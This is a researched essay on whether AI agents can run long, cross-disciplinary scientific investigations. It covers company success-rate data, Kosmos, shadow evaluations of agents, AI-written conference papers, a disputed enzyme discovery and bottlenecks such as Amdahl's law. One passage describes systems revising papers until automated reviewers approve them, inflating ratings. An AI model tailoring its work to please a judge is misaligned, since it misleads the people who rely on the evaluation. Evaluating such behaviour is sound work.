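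That definition doesn't include a success rate. The same report says that success generally improved between January and July, but that over the last six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. This is reasonable for finding a trend, but the cases that are hard to judge may well be the ones most like open research.

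OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), focuses on work that agents finished without help. For tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

These figures also count against a constant failure rate. Suppose a typical task took three hours in the shorter group and six in the longer one. At a constant failure rate, completing a longer task would be as hard as completing two shorter ones in a row. In October, the success rate would then have fallen from 46 per cent on shorter tasks to 21 per cent on longer ones, but the observed rate on longer tasks was 35 per cent. In March, it would have fallen from 23 to 5 per cent, but the observed rate was 13 per cent. One possible reason for the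 smaller drops is that researchers choose carefully which long tasks to hand over.

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help. It combines figures from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
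|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

In broader categories, agents succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analysis and 43 per cent of work on research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The gap in success rate between monitoring a training run and writing code to serve a model is more than twice the improvement since March. The kind of task may therefore be a better guide to whether an agent will succeed than the task's length.

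EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about the trend. OpenAI had updated its method, so the November figures aren't directly comparable with those from September. Researchers may also have changed what they asked agents to do. Learning to choose tasks that suit agents would raise the success rate even without a better model, while choosing more ambitious tasks would make the figures understate the improvement. OpenAI says the comparison can't separate these changes from changes in the models' abilities.

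People at OpenAI still supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in safety and in post-training, which turns a trained model into a useful assistant, said people came up with all the main ideas in their areas, although models helped implement them. Researchers in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, said they had developed some solutions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff also thought they were still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher doubted that this advantage would last long.

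OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily despite the failures. In October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. By the middle of the month, more than two-thirds were running at least four agents at once. In a survey, 101 research staff said how much they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its members. The question was hypothetical, so the answers show enthusiasm more than a measured gain.

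A system that usually fails can still save time if checking its work is quick. Suppose an agent finishes 35 per cent of its six-hour tasks, and a researcher needs half an hour to check each result. The researcher saves 2.1 hours of work per task on average and spends 0.5 hours checking. If checking took three hours, the researcher would lose time overall. TechRadar reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, so half an hour may be too little for some tasks.

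Naam uses the company figures to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published similar data. At the same success rate, extrapolations from METR's tests give task lengths 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

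Part of this gap comes from how each side measures time. METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who already knows the software might finish up to ten times faster. The rest is probably because ordinary work is less clearly defined than a test. Colleagues who ask for help often don't specify what counts as success, which the writer of a test task has to do. A vague request can cause an agent to fail a ten-minute task as easily as a ten-hour one, which would help explain why agents fail so many short tasks at these companies.

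METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October, and staff told it that research advances mainly with AI assistance and much less through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That agrees with OpenAI's account. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before publication, so readers cannot check much of it.

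### Do these figures apply to other sciences?

Success rates in software benefit from quick feedback that many sciences lack. A coding agent can run its program after every change, see what has broken and repair it, often within seconds. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps in both programming and toxicology, but finds and fixes 90 per cent of its mistakes in programming and only half in toxicology. Over 100 steps, its chance of success would be 90 per cent in programming and 61 per cent in toxicology.

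Researchers could estimate the share of errors an agent catches in laboratory work by planting a plausible error in its records, such as two swapped sample labels, and counting how often the agent finds it before drawing a conclusion. A time horizon doesn't measure this share separately, because it depends on both the errors an agent avoids and those it repairs.

Training probably widens the gap between fields. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Newsroom America explains that this method works best when software can check the answer, and is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

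METR's November update included work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised and that much more work was needed for a fuller understanding. These are only two kinds of task, but designing a test is part of AI research. If success at programming does not carry over to research design in the same field, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to toxicology.

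OpenAI's results complicate this explanation, because the agents did worst at writing code for finished models, even though engineers can test that code. Being easy to check is therefore not enough to make a task easy for an agent. Perhaps the agents struggled because this work involves large systems with many unwritten requirements.

An older comparison suggests that human experts have also been better than AI agents at using additional time. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) gave seven problems in machine-learning research to 61 experts and to AI agents based on models that are now long out of date. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Current models would do far better, but the test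 shows that a lead on short tasks can disappear on longer ones. *RE-Bench* also notes that its problems had clearer goals and faster feedback than real research engineering.

Evidence from outside software is limited. In 2025 METR looked for similar trends in other areas, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs, but warned that much of the data was less robust. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the use of METR's chart, which measures software tasks, to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office and professional workers. In the sciences, GPT-6 Astra did far better on Terminal-Bench-Science than on *LabBench*'s criteria for designing experiments. The two tests use different scoring, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that skill with software carries over much better to scientific computing than to deciding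 what to do in a laboratory.

Human working time may also be a misleading measure of laboratory work. During the coho tests, researchers spent hours waiting to see whether fish survived, and waiting involves few decisions that an agent could get wrong. A 100-hour laboratory project could therefore be easier to complete than 100 hours of programming. But each mistake would be harder to fix, because fixing it could mean collecting new samples or waiting for another spawning season.

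Slow feedback also makes it harder to compensate for failure by trying again. An agent with a 1.3 per cent chance of completing a project would have a 50 per cent chance of at least one success in 53 independent attempts. In mathematics, software can check a proof, so a company might pay for all 53. In the search for the coho poison, 53 attempts could have produced 53 different candidate chemicals, which researchers would have had to test on live fish.

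## What happened when they were given whole investigations?

Time horizons and success rates are only indirect evidence of how a system would do on a whole investigation. Several teams have tested this directly by giving a system a question and judging the finished result. Most of these attempts were in research that runs entirely on computers, where an experiment may take minutes and nobody has to wait for slow changes in nature.

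### Kosmos

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company that shares several researchers with FutureHouse, the non-profit behind Robin. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Kosmos* as a solution to a known problem with earlier research agents, which could take only a limited number of actions before their work lost coherence.

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an open-ended objective. In each cycle, the system starts up to ten tasks. Copies of one agent write and run analysis code, while copies of another search the literature. The agents share their findings through a structured record, which the developers call a world model. (In JANUS, the term meant a model that predicts the value of an experiment.) After each cycle, Kosmos adds summaries of the results to the record and uses it to choose the next tasks. When it judges the objective complete, it writes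 three or four reports, in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind it.

A run lasts up to 12 hours. The average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, produces 42,000 lines of code, and covers 1,500 papers.

To measure accuracy, the team asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts did their own analyses or literature searches, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

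| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements interpret the data in light of the literature, so they are the closest of the three types to a discovery. They were also the least accurate, although with only 19 statements, their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. A scientist who received a Kosmos report would therefore need to check its main conclusions more carefully than its calculations.

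Seven academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a 20-cycle run did the equivalent of about six months of their own research. The developers estimated 4.1 months, assuming that a person takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis. At those rates, reading the run's 1,500 papers would take 375 hours and doing the analyses 332, so reading accounts for more than half of the developers' estimate. Few scientists would read that many papers for one question. The groups' estimate of the work done only about doubled when a run went from five cycles to 20.

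One of the seven discoveries that the team presents draws on an experiment in which scientists activated certain brain cells in mice, which cooled the animals and protected their brains from injury. The scientists gave Kosmos measurements of the chemicals in the brains and asked which changes might explain the protection. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which saves energy. The scientists had reached the same conclusion but had not yet published it. Kosmos also tried to rule out that the brains were making new building blocks. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not settle this, because the measurements showed the amounts of the chemicals at one moment and not how quickly they were forming.

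The agreement is good evidence that Kosmos can analyse a dataset as a specialist would. Both analyses used the same measurements, though, so it adds no independent evidence about mice.

The discoveries come from metabolomics (the study of the small molecules in living things), materials science, neuroscience and statistical genetics. Each used one type of data from one field, so although Kosmos can work on many subjects, it did not have to connect distant ones within a run. It also cannot collect new data. It could have analysed the surveys of Seattle's streams, but somebody else would have had to put healthy coho into artificial runoff.

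### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents a harder task and graded them more strictly. They took the central questions of two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. Agents received each question without the paper. The team that wrote the paper had spent months on the question, and it graded the agents' answers as it would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

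Agents investigated two questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how a model that predicts from tables of data could detect that new data no longer resemble the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access.

The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. But the engineering was good. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, and nine of the 11 who answered expected them to. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable draft.

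The agents' early ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the ones the authors had started with. But each agent tested its most ambitious hypothesis first, on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. It then did the same with the next, and ended up with its weakest idea. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, which did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

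An agent that treats a negative result from a small experiment like one from a large experiment will discard many good ideas. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and a small experiment would detect a true effect only 30 per cent of the time and report a false one 5 per cent of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the hypothesis still has a 42 per cent chance of being true. If a larger experiment with the same false-positive rate detects a true effect 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 10 per cent.

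The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, that copy never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a full review.

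The agents were better at finding errors in their own calculations. When a repeat of one experiment seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. In terms of the earlier formula for errors, the agents repaired a large share of their technical mistakes but very few of their mistakes about what to investigate.

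Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the answers, and they may have preferred their own approach. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, nearly all the same problems appeared, so they were not limited to one model or harness. Companies have since released stronger models, and the team plans to repeat the evaluation with some of them.

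### Papers that passed peer review

Other developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist with university researchers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system proposes ideas in machine learning, checks them against the literature, writes code, runs experiments and drafts a paper. The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. The organisers had agreed to this, and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

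One of the three papers received an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as promised. The other two scored below the threshold. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical human papers. The team also picked the most promising outputs at every stage, although it did not change them. It judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent of submissions.

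The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop that had asked for ideas that didn't work. The agents in the shadow evaluations also got negative results, but their graders thought the experiments were too weak to support those results.

Acceptance is also partly luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. A developer could therefore submit dozens of AI-generated papers and mention only the successes. Yamada and colleagues disclosed all three of their results, which makes their one success more informative.

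ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted a paper from Sakana's newer system, The Agentic Scientist. The paper is about error diffusion, a way to train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that people did this research with a development version of the system and made limited edits to the text. The conference was more demanding than a workshop, but the system did less of the work alone.

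Its design addresses some of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues found. Each cycle uses two agents. The first can read the project's records but cannot run anything, and must write down a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan, and the criteria for judging the test. The second carries out the test. Because the hypothesis is recorded first, it is harder to adjust after the result arrives. When the system drafts a paper, another agent compares the claims with the data. The system can also periodically archive its history and continue with only its best program, so that earlier work does not bias its next ideas.

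Working alone, The Agentic Scientist developed an optimisation method that matched or beat CMA-ES, a well-established one, on five of seven simulated control tasks. But Lange and colleagues write that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to make small improvements to whatever already works. This admission has some credibility because they have an interest in the success of such agents.

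Other studies have found the same problem. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents began with varied ideas, but once something worked they mostly adjusted settings and averaged models. Claude Code repeatedly presented the cosine learning-rate schedule, a long-standing way to adjust the size of training steps, as a creative breakthrough. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that agents' ideas were more alike than people's later research and stayed closer to the papers they started from. Larger models and more elaborate teams of agents did not fundamentally change this. A system that stays close to its starting papers is unlikely to connect fields as distant as salmon biology and rubber chemistry.

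### Can automated reviewers show that AI papers are better?

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a fully autonomous system. The Google Cloud researchers gave their system, also called ScientistTwo, 107 problems from papers accepted by leading AI conferences. They report that it improved on the published method in 86 cases, by an average of 25.2 per cent, and that AI reviewers rated its papers higher than human ones.

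ScientistTwo starts by listing the limitations of the published method. It proposes ways to overcome them, ranks these by novelty and tries the best on a small part of the benchmark. Ideas that do well go on to the full benchmark. The system then combines and refines them, removes components that do not help, and writes a paper. A simulated reviewer criticises the draft, and other agents run further experiments to answer the criticism.

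The improved scores are better evidence than the ratings, because anyone with the code can rerun it. As with Arbor, the scores may still be somewhat too high, because the benchmark used for the final score is also used to help choose which ideas to keep. If 20 variants were all as good as the published method, and chance typically moved a score by one point (one standard deviation), the best of the 20 would appear almost two points better. The published papers also supplied a well-defined problem, a way to measure success and a method that already worked. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to find all of these for themselves, which probably explains much of the difference in outcomes.

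There are several reasons to doubt the ratings. ScientistTwo revises its papers until they satisfy a simulated reviewer, so they are already tailored to this kind of judge. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the two tools that rated the papers, recommended accepting early drafts in the shadow evaluations, and Kirgis and colleagues found it the most lenient of the tools they used. The other tool, ScholarPeer, runs on a version of Google's own Gemini, according to *ScientistOne* (2026).

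Results from other automated reviewers are similar. Yamada and colleagues built one that was about as accurate overall as human reviewers but made different mistakes. It accepted 52 per cent of the 2025 conference papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. In *MLReplicate* (2026), human experts read ten AI-written papers that had passed automated review and were much more critical than the automated reviewers had been.

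But when *FARS* (2026) used the Stanford tool to compare papers from several autonomous systems, only 1.8 per cent of the 165 papers by FARS reached the acceptance threshold, and no paper from the other systems did. ScientistTwo's high ratings may therefore mean that its papers are better than those of earlier AI systems. Showing that they are better than human papers would require human experts to read both without knowing which were which.

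Human and automated reviewers can disagree about whether a paper is readable. ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer, gave the AI-written papers in *ScientistOne* their highest marks for clarity and their lowest for soundness. The human graders of the shadow evaluations complained about both clarity and soundness, and one described the writing as "dense and heavily hedged".

### Who discovered the enzyme?

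On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists had given it five known reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked it to look for new ones. Claude's agents wrote their own software to search databases of genes from the sea, the soil and other places, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from the *New York Times*).

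According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, selected 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one enzyme, a little like the pattern in CRISPR, and wrote a report. Anthropic's scientists then analysed the system and tested it in the laboratory. They named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs, and said that the AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

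A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He had found the enzymes in 2022, and a biotechnology company included them in a 2023 patent application that named him as a co-inventor. His group had also identified the repeating pattern more than a year before the announcement, he said, but had not published it. He had used Claude for much of this work and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. Anthropic's work looked especially familiar to him where Claude had found support for its idea in data from a 2022 experiment, because his group had analysed the same data for the same purpose and discussed it with Claude.

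Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company acknowledged that other researchers had already identified the enzyme but claimed credit for recognising the pattern beside it.

Mestre has a good case that he was first. The *New York Times* reviewed messages and figures that documented his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had been discussing the enzymes with Mestre for years. Anthropic was apparently the first to describe the complete system in public. In science, credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, but that custom assumes that the group that published first did not learn about the work from the other group.

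It is much less clear whether Claude's finding was independent. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the model did not learn of the pattern by training on Mestre's conversations. Mestre says he cannot show that the company took his work. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that Anthropic's report has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much these experts narrowed the search. The model could also have drawn on the patent application if its text was available, although the application may have listed the enzyme without describing the repeating pattern.

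Anthropic could answer part of this by publishing the prompts and the agents' logs. Someone could also give the same five examples and prompts to a model from a company whose software Mestre had never used. If that model found the pattern, there would be less reason to suspect that Claude needed his information. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might be worse at biology.

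The dispute doesn't cast doubt on the pattern itself. If the two groups worked independently, Mestre's results are evidence that the system is real, though they make Claude's discovery less original. Nobody has yet established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

The case also shows a weakness in a common safeguard, the use of unpublished questions in tests such as the shadow evaluations. Many scientists now use AI systems to write code and edit drafts, as Mestre did, so an unpublished question may already have been entered into a company's chatbot. Testers have to rely on the company's assurance that it did not train on those conversations, or choose researchers who kept their work away from the model.

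### Were any of the investigations both long and broad?

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports Anthropic's account of how two of its models designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets, as many drugs do. Claude chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates. In one version of the work, it had up to 12,500 hours of GPU time in a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously.

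The other result is the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* credits to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. The proof originally took 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic used Claude to reduce it to 76,000. It is a very long piece of reasoning, but it belongs to one discipline.

The table compares the scientific and historical cases. Where there is no comparable elapsed time, it gives the amount of work.

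| Case | Disciplines crossed | Elapsed time or amount of work | What people did | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous sketchbook | Two specialisms within history | 22 minutes | Chose the question, obtained and judged the diary | No published check |
| Kosmos | One field per discovery | Up to 12 hours | Supplied the data and objective | Experts judged 79.4% of sampled statements accurate |
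| Enzyme search | Genetics of viruses and bacteria | 21 hours, then laboratory tests | Gave examples, did the tests | Another group reports the same system; independence disputed |
| Protein binders | Protein design | Up to 48 hours | Wrote a long prompt, supplied tools | Company's own account |
| Shadow evaluations | AI research | Six days | Fixed a fault, extended the deadline, asked for a rewrite | Original authors rejected both papers |
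| One-pot reaction (Gemini and Maria) | Chemistry | 31 days | Adjusted the plans, found the incompatible ingredients | Repeated only by the team |
| TEMPO additive (GPT-5.4 and Maria) | Chemistry | Three months | Guided and chose proposals, approved experiments | Four chemists read the paper; no repeat when announced |
| The AI Scientist | Machine learning | Three workshop papers | Selected outputs at each stage | Reviewers passed one of three |
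| The Agentic Scientist | Machine learning and artificial life | One conference paper | Shared the research, edited the text | Conference accepted the paper |
| ScientistTwo | Machine learning, applied to many subjects | 107 problems | Supplied published papers to improve on | Ratings from automated reviewers |
| Chalmers yeast project | Yeast biology | Two rounds of experiments | Selected hypotheses, moved samples | Peer review; no known repeat |
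| Robin | Eye disease and drug discovery | Several rounds of experiments | Did laboratory tests, overrode some proposals | Peer review; no known repeat |

The long cases are narrow. The two longest are both about improving or inventing a chemical reaction. The short cases aren't very broad either. The sketchbook search stayed within history, and most of the others stayed within one field. The table therefore can't show whether breadth makes a long project harder, because none of the projects was both long and broad.

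Elapsed time also exaggerates how long the systems kept a project going on their own. The chemistry projects lasted weeks or months, but people guided the work between rounds, and laboratory work took up some of the time. These projects used what Jedlička calls hybrid experimental systems, in which AI is connected to robotic equipment. The longest continuous attempt in the table without scientific guidance was the shadow evaluation, and it failed. Kosmos had the highest estimate of human work replaced by a single run, at four to six months.

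None of the cases clearly combines all four abilities. The chemistry systems proposed experiments and used real laboratory equipment, but they made connections only within chemistry, and people helped move the project from one stage to the next. Robin combined reading, hypotheses and data analysis, but *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) notes that human researchers did its laboratory work. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to keep context, design experiments and use tools for six days within a single discipline, and they fell short in designing the experiments.

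Kosmos comes closest to carrying out a long research project that spans several disciplines. It keeps a shared record, chooses its next analyses, and coordinates two kinds of agent across many subjects. However, it analyses data that people have already collected, it has to maintain its record for only 12 hours, and its reports are least accurate when they combine data with the literature.

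## What would still slow research if the systems improved?

Some obstacles to long AI-led investigations are faults in the systems, which better models and harnesses may fix. For example, agents lose instructions when they summarise their work, rank the right experiment second and drop good ideas after one weak test. Other obstacles come from the research itself. Adult coho salmon return to Seattle's streams in autumn, so a researcher who needs them has to wait, however well she reasons. We can identify the obstacles that would remain by imagining a system that reasons perfectly and asking what it would still have to wait for.

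### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a share *f* of the time becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 40 for reasoning and analysis and 60 for experiments. If an AI system does the reasoning and analysis ten times faster, that work takes 4 weeks and the whole project takes 64, which is about 1.56 times faster. Even if the reasoning and analysis took no time, the experiments would still take 60 weeks, so the project could be at most about 1.67 times faster.

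The result depends heavily on *f*. If analysis takes up 95 per cent of a project, the same improvement makes the whole project 6.9 times faster, and no improvement in analysis alone could make it more than 20 times faster. This is one reason to expect the largest early gains in research that runs entirely on computers.

The law treats the 60 weeks as fixed, but a system could shorten them by choosing experiments well or lengthen them by choosing badly, as the 384 reactions with incompatible ingredients showed. People may also need time to check the system's output. The table shows how such changes would affect the 100-week project.

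| Change | Reasoning | Experiments | Extra checking | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ten times faster | 4 | 60 | 0 | 64 | 1.56 |
| Half as many experiments | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Both | 4 | 30 | 0 | 34 | 2.94 |
| Both, with 15 weeks of checking | 4 | 30 | 15 | 49 | 2.04 |
| Faster reasoning, a fifth more experiments | 4 | 72 | 0 | 76 | 1.32 |

Halving the experiments helps almost as much as reasoning ten times faster, and the combination helps far more than either.

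The coho search included a change of this kind. Once the researchers could test young coho, they no longer had to wait for the autumn run. Faster analysis of the adult fish could not have saved that time. But to find this shortcut, even a perfect reasoner would have had to doubt the earlier conclusion that only adults were affected and run another experiment on young fish.

### Amodei's list

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) asks a similar question about a hypothetical system he calls "powerful AI". This model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can direct laboratory equipment. It runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when something else is scarce. More pilots, for example, add little to an air force that is short of planes. Amodei suggests asking the same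 about extra intelligence.

The first limit on his list is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far more intelligent forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and institutions cause delays, for example in clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics impose limits, such as how many components fit on a chip.

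Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing a test on cells to replace an experiment on animals. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of his examples are new methods, such as CRISPR and genome sequencing. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. He therefore expects AI to shorten the 60 weeks of experiments as well as the 40 weeks of reasoning, and predicts that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

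His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also seem to come later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. And since many discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers could pursue them in parallel.

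This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Successful scientists attract money and good colleagues, which could also explain why they succeed again. CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks, because researchers spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out what the system did in bacteria. Better reasoning might have shortened that work, but researchers would still have needed to run experiments.

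A contributor to *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, thinks Amodei is too cautious, because nobody can be confident that most of the bottlenecks he lists are unavoidable. That is true of the list as a whole, but for any particular experiment, somebody still has to find a workaround and show that the quicker test gives the same answer as the slow one.

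### The pace of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect human institutions to remain a limit for much longer. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took time to transform society. It distinguishes the invention of a method, its development into products and the spread of those products, each of which has its own pace. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, language models are an invention and an AI code editor is a product based on them. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind technical ability, because organisations and regulators limit how fast it can spread.

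A single laboratory can adopt a new system without waiting for everyone else, so this argument applies more to using a discovery than to making one. An AI system might quickly find a substitute for 6PPD, but tyre makers and regulators would still want evidence that the tyres were safe. Amodei and his critics are therefore partly discussing different things. They disagree most directly about work such as drug research, where the final experiment is a clinical trial and a regulator helps decide how it runs. Amodei hopes AI will help improve the trial system.

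*AI is not normal technology*, a later reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI an ordinary technology. The criticism is fair, since a slow start is compatible with very different outcomes later. But whether AI is a normal technology matters less to the length of an investigation than whether particular delays persist. For example, a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years can't finish sooner under either view of AI.

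### Quick checks and slow ones

The slow experiments and missing data that Amodei describes both affect how quickly a system can learn that it is wrong. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review, treats this speed as the main difference between mathematics and biomedicine. In mathematics, and in searches for better computer programs, checking often takes so little time and so few resources that a system can generate huge numbers of candidates, score them all and build on the best. This approach has improved results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

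A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result usually doesn't fully settle the question. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true and each test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. If the tests err independently, researchers who want to be at least 95 per cent sure must keep testing until one answer has four more results in its favour than the other, which takes about nine tests on average. At a week per test, testing one hypothesis would take about two months, while a proof checker might need minutes.

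Researchers could run the nine tests at the same time, but they would need nine times the equipment, and they could not use the first result to improve the second test. The tests could also share a flaw, such as a contaminated batch of cells.

Slow checks also make it harder to improve the systems. In their review, Zitnik and colleagues say that biomedical agents will have to learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback over projects that last from days to months. They describe current examples of the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "often anecdotal". They propose that an AI system keep comparing hypotheses with new results and record which hypothesis led to each result, while scientists choose the experiments. This record would help prevent wasted experiments, but scientists would still have to wait for cells to grow.

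### 722 manuscripts to check

Even in mathematics, systems can now produce results faster than people can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely produced by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need about 15 years to check them all.

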